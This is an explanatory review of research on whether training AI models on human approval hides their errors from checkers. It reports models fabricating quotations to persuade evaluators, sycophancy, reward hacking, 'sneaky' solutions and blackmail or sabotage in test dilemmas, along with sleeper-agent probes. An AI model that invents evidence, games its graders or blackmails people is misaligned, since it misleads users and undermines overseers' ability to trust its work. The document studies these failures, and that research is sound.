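Burns and colleagues tested this on AI models in 2023, with a weak model in place of the human teacher. They trained a stronger model on the weak model's judgements, without showing it the true answers, and it corrected some of its teacher's mistakes. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the stronger model reliably did better after some unsupervised training on material related to the task. This suggests the feedback was partly bringing out concepts the model already had.

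There is other evidence that models hold knowledge they don't express. They can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found signals inside them that predict whether a statement is true even when the wording is misleading. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described two ways a model might learn to use such knowledge. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence the judge has. Both get the same rating when the judge is right, but the human simulator gets a better one when the judge is wrong. Burns and colleagues' result gives some reason to hope that models will learn direct translation, but a model that avoids only some of its teacher's mistakes may be learning a bit of both.

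Anthropic later had Claude look for ways in which weak models could supervise stronger ones. It then had Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports improvements on the target benchmarks for all ten, without a loss of capability. That is impressive, but Anthropic defined success by those benchmarks, so the result is evidence about failures that somebody had already found a way to measure.

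### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Software offers the best example of checking that doesn't depend on what people notice. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company worked with Theorem, a firm that specialises in proving properties of software, and had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries had already been through fuzzing, in which a computer runs a program on enormous numbers of partly random inputs to see if any make it fail. Fuzzing leaves behind the faults that hardly any input triggers, much like the rare faults in IBM's products.

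The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that an automatic conversion turned each existing fuzzing test into a formal specification. Claude then had to prove that the compiled program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, rather than only on the inputs a fuzzing test tries. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

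The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Reading them at one line per second without stopping would take more than five years, but nobody has to, because a proof checker verifies them. Writing more persuasively does not help a model get an invalid proof past the checker. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

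The checker cannot detect whether the model proved the right thing. A file-reading library could misread every file, and a proof that it never crashes would still be valid. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to specifying what the software should do and choosing the right assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification and so benefits from the need for experts, but they are clearly right about this. In another case, Claude worked from a fuller specification and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard.

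With formal proof, people can still miss errors, but only in the specification, which they can read far more carefully than 180 million lines of proof. Unfortunately, nobody knows how to write a specification for most hard-to-check tasks.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Where no such check exists, much depends on whether training in situations that people have checked also improves behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this question for misconduct rather than factual error. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

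When given ethical dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. Researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining that option in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

They then tried quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. This is good evidence that training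 can improve behavior well beyond the cases it covers if the examples teach the reasons for an action as well as the action itself.

But in the same study, training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate on the test without improving the results of separate audits. Anthropic had used such training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. This is very close to the fear that errors will move to where checkers cannot see them. When the researchers used scores from Anthropic's reward model to choose training examples, the results were worse than with the simple filter that had reached 15%. They suspect that the scores were a poor measure of proper behaviour in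 these dilemmas.

Other experiments show that carry-over depends on what a model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. The examples people approve may therefore not determine what a model will do in cases that nobody rated.

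OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is more discouraging. Its researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, which made it behave worse in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after reasoning training and was absent from more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference in these tests either. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents persisted after reinforcement learning. Their follow-up training, which was aimed at harmlessness, may explain part of the disagreement, as may differences between the models and documents.

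In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' study, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary of experience, not a controlled experiment, but Lindsey works at the company that reported the best results and had newer models in mind. It seems fair to conclude that carry-over is possible but that nobody can yet count on it.

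### Telling the model who is judging

If raters have known weaknesses, developers could tell the model about them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes attaching a description of the evaluator to every training example. The model can then learn that certain answers please a certain kind of evaluator, instead of learning that they are good. When people use the finished model, it is given a description of an ideal evaluator, which never appeared in training.

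The researchers trained a small Llama model on political answers with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator. It treated opposing requests even-handedly 64.8% of the time after training with correct labels, 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with labels assigned at random. The model without this training reached 82%, although it refused more often. Correct labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased examples. The researchers treat the result as a rough indication because a Claude model graded the answers and a closely related Claude model had written the training examples.

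In the second experiment, a small Qwen model had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. It earned 1 point for correcting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with it, and the label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility". Averaged over that range, agreeing with a wrong sum earned as much as correcting it, so training without labels gave the model no incentive to correct the user. With the label set to 0%, lower than any in training, the rate of wrongly agreeing was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These averages combine six training runs that went well and three in which the model remained sycophantic.

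The sums are an easy case. A model of this size can surely add 3 and 4, so the problem was getting it to report what it already knew. Training also rewarded honesty with the less suggestible evaluators, and the model only had to extend that honesty to an even stricter one. The political experiment was harder in this respect because all its examples were slanted.

To use the method against unnoticed errors, developers would need to describe how their raters fall short. The researchers argue that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. This is plausible for a known weakness, such as having only three minutes to read a long passage, but much less plausible for a mistake that the whole field shares. The researchers also admit that a model might disregard the description of an ideal judge if it has learned that no such judge exists.

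### What would tell these views apart

If missing knowledge causes most obscure errors, a model should make more of them on facts that appear less often in its training text, whether or not those facts are easy to check. It should do about as badly on an easily checked fact, such as the population of a remote village, as on an equally rare fact that hardly anyone can confirm. If training instead shifts errors toward what checkers cannot detect, the model should do worse on the fact that is hard to confirm, and the gap should widen as training goes on. If missing knowledge is the cause, the base model should already make most of the finished model's mistakes. Errors should also fall when developers give credit for "I don't know" or let the model search, even if raters get no better at spotting them.

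If training carries over to unchecked work, errors that raters cannot detect should fall at roughly the same rate as errors they can detect. In the selection model, errors that were easy to detect fell much faster than those that were hard to detect. Both views allow the total number of unnoticed errors to drop, so a drop would not show which view is right. Researchers would have to compare how fast the two kinds of error fall, using gold labels for both.

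A sharper test would use questions on which most raters share a false belief. A model that has learned to aim for correct answers will contradict the raters and get lower scores, while one that has learned to predict their approval will agree with them.

Neither missing knowledge nor successful carry-over would explain why the same wrong answer became more convincing after training. If experiments show this happening, the ratings must be causing some of the harm.

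## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested directly for a persuasion effect in a study presented at ICLR 2025. In 150 hours of human evaluation, they showed people models' wrong answers from before and after RLHF and counted how many were approved each time. People approved far more of the wrong answers after RLHF, although the models had hardly become more accurate.

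The evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports faults in the training code that cast doubt on half of that study.

### How the experiment worked

In the reading task, a model gets a question about a long passage, chooses between two answers and argues for its choice. The questions come from the QuALITY dataset, which gives four answers to each. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the wrong one with the most votes from human readers. In the programming task, a model writes a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises.

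Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The reading model, Meta's Llama 2, first learned to imitate 531 example answers with arguments, and the programming model, DeepSeek-Coder, first learned to imitate 2,148 example programs. Both then went through RLHF, and "before" and "after" here refer to that step alone.

For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and pick the better reply. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, the crude imitation of a human evaluator described earlier.

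Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the reading answers and 20 to judge the programs. After a trial round, they dropped those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be copying from ChatGPT. The 35 remaining readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes for each answer. The ten remaining programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of a model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

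Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only 75% and 100% counted as approval. Someone who gave a wrong answer 50% was therefore counted as having caught the error. This makes the false positive rates somewhat lower than they would be if evaluators had been forced to choose between correct and incorrect.

### More approval without more accuracy

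| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The abstract gives two of the rises in the false positive rate as 24.1% and 18.3%, meaning percentage points. The first is the reading model's rise from 41.0% to 65.1% after training with the task-specific reward, a relative increase of more than half. In other words, evaluators caught 59% of the model's wrong answers before this training and only 35% afterwards.

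Accuracy barely moved in any of the three cases. As Chandna and colleagues interpret the results, the reading model trained with the general reward was right about 52% of the time before RLHF and about 50% afterwards, no better than guessing between two options. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong, which is worse than guessing. The evaluators also seem to have rejected more correct answers, because approval rose by 24 points for wrong answers but only 6 points overall.

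These figures suggest that unnoticed errors rose in number as well as in share. Out of every 100 questions with the general reward, the model got about 48 wrong before training, and evaluators missed about 22 of those errors. After training it got 50 wrong, and they missed about 35. These counts assume that the false positive rate, which comes from a subset of the questions, holds for all the wrong answers. In the selection model, training corrected so many errors that the number of unnoticed ones could rise only if it disguised a certain fraction of errors. Here it corrected almost none, so corrections did not offset the errors it disguised.

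Carelessness can't explain why evaluators made more errors. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The statistical evidence for programming is weak, though, because there were only ten programmers, and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

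Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, more of them approved wrong answers with 100% confidence. In the programming task, confidence mostly moved to 75%, perhaps because the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Comparing the same mistakes

The false positive rate can rise through the selection effect alone, without any argument becoming more persuasive. Suppose a model answers 40 questions wrongly. Evaluators approve 4 of the 20 answers with clumsy arguments and 12 of the 20 with fluent ones, so the false positive rate is 16 out of 40, or 40%. If training then corrects the 20 clumsy answers and leaves the fluent ones unchanged, the rate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%.

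Among only the 20 questions that the model got wrong both times, the rate is 60% before and 60% after, so the apparent rise disappears. This is why Wen and colleagues computed their false positive rates on questions of this kind. Each of their comparisons uses roughly 100 such questions, so chance could easily move each rise by about 13 points in either direction. The rises are therefore probably real, but we know their sizes only roughly.

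The method works well for the reading task, where only the argument could have changed. It works less well for programs, because a program can contain several mistakes at once. If training removes a mistake that a simple test would reveal but leaves one that only a complicated test would catch, the program is still wrong, and people are more likely to approve it. This is the selection effect within a single program, and the comparison cannot separate it from persuasion.

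The published examples suggest that training made some programs less wrong and made some wrong programs more convincing. In one example, the original model's program passed none of the tests in the full suite and failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the suite and all four of the evaluator's tests. In another, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the suite and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluators approved the trained model's program and rejected the original model's.

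### How wrong answers got past people

Much of the persuasion in the reading task came from invented evidence. One question was about what happens when money moves to open-access journals, which are free to read. The original model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about publishers having more to invest. After RLHF, the model defended the same answer with what looked like passages from the article, complete with studies, dates and sums of money. The evidence was fabricated, but the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". According to Wen and colleagues, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer.

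The original model also contradicted itself, which exposed its errors. In one case it argued at length for option A and then drifted into supporting option B. The trained model argued consistently for one answer. It picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it made subtler errors about cause and effect. These changes all improve the writing, and we would welcome most of them in an argument for a correct answer.

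The programmers tended to look first for code that would crash in unusual cases. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The original program looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there were any, a mistake an experienced reader spots at once. The trained model's program didn't make this mistake and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, but it was still wrong.

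Programs from the trained model were also harder to read. They had more tangled conditions and fewer helper functions, the named pieces into which programmers usually divide their work. Evaluators who could not follow the logic ran a few simple tests instead, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. It is hard to say whether that reward also caused the tangled style, since a reward for passing tests does not depend on style.

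Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether something is amiss. An earlier probe had been tested on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when its prompt contains a trigger. It scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On the models trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. A likely reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, which leaves a trace in its internal activity, while a model that writes a wrong program without detecting the error makes no such switch.

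### Rewarding the truth instead

If flawed rewards caused the rise in false positives, a perfect reward should prevent it. Wen and colleagues tested this by training the same models again, but rewarding the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test in the suite. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

Accuracy improved, while approval rose slightly in one task and fell in the other. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. In the reading task, training had not rewarded the model for arguing well, so its arguments were weak and many evaluators said they were unsure. The programmers' confidence became a better predictor of whether a program was correct.

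The reinforcement learning was otherwise the same, so this is useful evidence that more training alone does not make a model misleading. But the reading half of the comparison shows less than it seems to, because unsure verdicts count as catches. An unconvincing argument for a wrong answer therefore keeps the false positive rate low even when the evaluator has no idea where the mistake is.

### What the reading model and its grader could not see

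Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this work by replacing the human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward, the reward model's score rose and accuracy slipped, as before. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time whatever the question, A in some runs and B in others. The model supplied with the code already answered B in 88.5% of cases before any RLHF.

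The explanation was that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the model saw roughly the first tenth. To estimate how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

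The reward model had less information, because it received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. It had no way to check whether an answer was correct or a quotation genuine, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded. An appendix to the original paper lists what the reward model received, and the story is not on the list, although Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions this. A reader could easily overlook the omission.

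A model without the whole passage cannot raise its score by being right more often. It can only pick an answer and defend it as plausibly as possible, with made-up quotations if necessary. The human evaluators had the whole passage and three minutes to discover that the quotations were false.

Chandna and colleagues therefore gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 cannot process texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters. They also had the model reason before answering, instead of answering first and justifying the answer afterwards as in the original. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's instructions to make it look for verified quotations. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gave the same letter every time.

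The researchers then removed the stories but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories accounts for most of the improvement. But unlike in the original set-up, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have caused this difference, and the researchers did not test which.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected about a third of them, and limited the programs to the same length. This limit may lead a model to write dense code, which would be harder for people to check. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect there.

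### What the corrected experiment leaves open

The re-examination also has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They corrected only one of the three set-ups. When they fixed the missing stories, they also changed the base model and the instructions. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which limited them to a few runs. Most importantly, nobody showed the corrected model's answers to people.

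The corrected experiment had no human verdicts, so it cannot show whether wrong answers became more convincing. Chandna and colleagues looked for "reward hacking", which they defined as a rising reward together with falling accuracy. That is a reasonable warning sign, but wrong answers can become more convincing without accuracy falling. In the run without the stories, the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, as we would expect if the arguments were getting better at supporting arbitrary answers. Even in the successful run, the model got 28% of questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers may well have become more persuasive.

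The corrected run does change the likely effect on the number of unnoticed errors. Suppose people missed 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study. With 51 wrong answers per 100 before training and 28 after, the number missed would fall from about 24 to about 20. It would rise only if people missed more than 85% of the remaining errors. The corrected set-up could therefore have a persuasion effect as large as the original study's and still leave users with fewer unnoticed errors.

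Chandna and colleagues printed a reply from the original authors, who say they used flawed supervision deliberately because they were studying what happens when rewards are flawed. They also say they did not instruct the models to deceive anyone, show them deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They add that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may still have to do it. They withheld the passage from the reward model to represent raters who have no time to check a long text, as earlier experiments had done.

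The argument about busy raters has some merit, since many people rate answers about documents they have not read. But according to Chandna and colleagues, the earlier experiments gave their judges other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. A rater's lack of time is also no reason to hide the story from the model, and the 482-token cutoff was far below Llama 2's limit of 4,096. All this is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which said that its effect "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted itself with studies that cause deception on purpose.

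The reading result therefore seems best understood as a finding about cases where neither the model nor its grader can determine the truth. Training then improves how the answer sounds, because it can improve nothing else. This fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which training favors honest work when the task is easy to do properly and the rater is hard to mislead. In the faulty set-up, the task was nearly impossible and misleading the reward model took no effort.

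Such situations also occur without faulty code. A model may have to forecast an event, interpret an ambiguous experiment or answer a question about a person who barely appears in its training text, and the rater may know no more than the model does. But a claim about these situations is much narrower than the claim that RLHF generally teaches models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt only that this study measured how strong the incentive is in ordinary training with paid raters.

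The programming result deserves more weight than the reading result because the programming model could see most of the problems in full and its grader ran a real but inadequate check. People still approved 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. The result most clearly supports the claim that when training rewards passing a weak check, the remaining errors are ones that similar weak checks miss. Part of this effect is selection inside the program, and part may be persuasion.

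### Confident wording

Other studies can show whether a persuasive manner misleads people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models to summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do everyday things. They added hidden instructions that made some outputs assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set to estimate the true error rate.

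| Style of the output | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive outputs contained the most factual errors, yet crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. Even if every error they reported was real, the crowdworkers caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive outputs, compared with 21% in outputs generated with no instruction and 57% in cautious ones. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so these errors were ones many of them could have found by looking.

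These percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked 300 outputs across five styles, or about 60 for each, so the 12.5% comes from only a handful of errors. They used their own judgments as the correct answers, and they knew what result they hoped to find. The errors also differed between styles. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Still, the gap between 9% and 57% is large, and it is in the direction everyday experience would suggest.

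Confidence seems to make people miss errors, but complicated language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in outputs full of technical terms as in outputs written for a child, although the researchers found somewhat fewer in the technical ones.

Raters also tended to give higher quality scores to more assertive outputs, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that they can't tell which causes which, since good answers may simply seem more assertive. But a reward model trained on such scores would learn this correlation, and reinforcement learning could then raise the score by making answers more confident. Factual errors reduced the quality scores much less than refusals to answer did.

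It is less clear whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary. The two models differ in many other ways, and Cohere also used human preference scores to train Command, though by a different method. The comparison also gives some grounds for hope, because Command got good scores with less assertive answers.

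*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later compared one AI assistant before and after RLHF, counting four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unsupported claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. On a benchmark called Marketplace, all four became more common after RLHF, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. This supports the idea that training for approval can encourage misleading language. The experiment does not measure how many errors people miss, because a vague or unsupported sentence may still be true, and a careful reader may notice that it is vague.

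### Solutions that are correct but hard to follow

If training on approval makes errors more convincing, one alternative is to reward only correct answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that this causes a problem of its own. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school arithmetic problems, such as how many minutes someone spent on an exam, and rewarded it only when the final answer was correct. No human or reward model judged the working.

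The model became very good at the problems, but it began to solve each one several times in different ways. Later in training, its working was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones at the start, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

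In this part of the study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so the model's growing accuracy could not distort the comparison. But the incorrect solutions differed between stages, so the drop may partly reflect a change in which errors remained.

This result can be reconciled with Wen and colleagues' control, in which training on the truth did little to raise the false positive rate, because a muddled solution can be hard to judge without being convincing. Neither training setup rewarded the model for explaining itself clearly, but the two studies measured different things. Wen and colleagues let confused readers say they were unsure and counted that as catching the error, while Kirchner and colleagues measured how often people reached the right verdict within the time limit.

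So people may get worse at checking a model's work even if no human approval goes into its training. This is at least as relevant as it was in 2024, now that developers rely heavily on rewards from automatic checks. It hardly matters for arithmetic, since a computer can compare the final answer with the known one. It matters more when people want to use the reasoning itself, or when a model that learned to reason this way is used on questions without known answers.

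### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They set up a game in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. In each round, the verifier first learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then plays either a helpful role, which earns a high reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, which earns a high reward for incorrect solutions that do so. The verifier's training data for the next round includes these new solutions, so it learns from the incorrect ones that it had just rated highly.

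Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. They also became easier for people to check, though no person had taken part in the training. By the end, contractors could judge them as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, and far more of the solutions were right. But the model was less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. It may be avoidable, for example by having one model solve the problem however works best and another rewrite the solution for a reader.

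The sneaky solutions came from training that aimed directly at persuasion. In an early round, one made obvious errors, claiming that 45 plus 90 is 110 and that three times 60 is 150. In a later round, a problem asked two flatmates to share the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution was neatly laid out but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore had the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Contractors became worse at spotting sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, although that finding comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers describe as flawed.

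The researchers also tried a version closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, whether its answer was right or wrong. People's accuracy at judging these solutions did not change significantly over three rounds, though it should have fallen if training for approval always made errors harder to see. This result also comes from the flawed pilot, and the researchers kept retraining the verifier on the correct answers, which most raters don't have. It is therefore weak evidence against a persuasion effect, but it suggests that a grader who keeps learning from its mistakes is much harder to exploit than one whose weaknesses stay fixed.

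The results depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, the prover produced rambling nonsense, perhaps because a verifier that weak cannot check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Training the prover to write for a somewhat weaker verifier apparently makes its solutions easier for people to read too.

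The method requires knowing the correct answers during training, because they determine which solutions earn the helpful reward and which earn the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be clear on problems with known answers would stay clear on problems without them, but they used only one set of easy arithmetic problems and did not test this.

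## Are errors gathering in rare facts, and did training put them there?

Few raters know how long a minor river is or when a small earthquake struck. If training on human approval leaves errors where raters miss them, we would expect models to make more errors on rare facts like these, and they do. But we would expect the same if they had seen those facts less often. To separate the two explanations, we need to compare models before and after the later stages of training.

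### How researchers measure rarity

The most direct measure of rarity is how often something appears in the text a model learned from. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted this for the people, places and things in two large collections of questions. Mallen and colleagues (2023) instead used Wikipedia page views for each subject. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that both studies found models knew much more about popular subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds that larger models and more training text have mostly helped with facts that were already common.

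Page views are convenient but measure public interest, not how much text a model has seen about a topic. They also vary by language. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between English and Chinese page views for rivers, but only 0.16 for natural disasters, so a disaster that is obscure to English readers may be well known to Chinese readers.

The correct answer is also less certain for rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out that sources often give different accounts of the same little-known fact. Even for the well-known Chicago River, Braslavski and colleagues found lengths of 156 miles on Wikipedia and 1.6 miles in Wikidata, its sister database.

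### Rivers, disasters and car models

Braslavski and colleagues asked three AI models to write about 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They divided each subject into three tiers by popularity, each with a third of the page views. About 41,000 rivers have an English Wikipedia page, and the top tier contained only 81 of them, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande. A program split each response into about 25 to 30 claims and checked them against the matching Wikipedia page. Factual precision is the share of claims that the page supported.

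GPT-5's precision was 0.74 to 0.88 for well-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 for little-known ones. For two much smaller models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, it was 0.53 to 0.74 for well-known subjects and 0.25 to 0.43 for little-known ones. Each cell in this table gives the error rate (1 minus precision) for well-known subjects, then for little-known ones, then the ratio between them.

| | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-5 |
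|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 42%, 75% (1.79) | 39%, 73% (1.87) | 26%, 50% (1.92) |
| Disasters | 28%, 57% (2.04) | 26%, 58% (2.23) | 12%, 37% (3.08) |
| Car models | 47%, 68% (1.45) | 42%, 65% (1.55) | 23%, 37% (1.61) |

GPT-5 made fewer errors in both tiers, and the gap between the tiers was smaller in percentage points. But its ratios were the highest, because it improved proportionally more on famous subjects. Someone who looked only at the ratios might conclude that errors were moving into obscure subjects.

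Better memory alone can produce this pattern, without any human checking. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of learning a fact each time it comes up in training. It will miss a fact with ten mentions 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and a fact with two mentions 81% of the time (0.9²), or 2.3 times as often. A better model with a 20% chance will miss them 11% and 64% of the time, so it misses the rarer fact 6 times as often. Both kinds of error have become less common, but rare facts make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

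However, the rise in the ratio may not be real. Wikipedia's pages on obscure subjects are often short, so some of the claims counted as errors were probably true. When the program could also consult other Wikipedia pages, GPT-5 had the lowest ratio for all three subjects (1.24 to 1.58). The extra pages also seem to have made the program misjudge some claims, since GPT-5's precision on famous disasters fell from 0.88 to 0.76 although its responses had not changed.

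Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths in the responses with Wikidata, a check that doesn't require a program to interpret a page. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for famous rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, while Llama's was 84 km and 223 km. GPT-5 gave lengths for 420 of the obscure rivers and Qwen for 507, so GPT-5 may sometimes have left out lengths it was less likely to get right. In all these checks, models made more errors about little-known subjects, but the results conflict on whether the errors of better models are more concentrated there.

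The models in that study had all been through post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models, which have had only pretraining, on two sets of questions. PopQA contains many obscure subjects, while TriviaQA consists of questions by quiz enthusiasts and leans towards common knowledge. All five models did worse on PopQA, by 16 or 17 percentage points. Mistral 7B, for example, answered 45% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 29% of those from PopQA. The two sets also differ in style, but this is still good evidence that errors are more common in obscure subjects before anyone has rated a model's answers.

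### The same models after post-training

In Huang and colleagues' figures, post-training also appears to make the concentration slightly stronger. The base models were 1.3 to 1.4 times as likely to get a PopQA question wrong as a TriviaQA question, and the post-trained models were 1.4 to 1.5 times as likely. Post-training reduced errors on both sets, but proportionally more on TriviaQA.

The paper's accuracy results contradict each other. Post-training raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points in the figures for separate question sets, but lowered it by 8 to 11 points in the main results for all 22,267 questions. Results from other studies are also mixed. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that base models can beat their post-trained counterparts at recalling facts. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of how things are distributed in the real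 world, post-trained models matched or beat their base versions overall, though some did worse on particular tasks.

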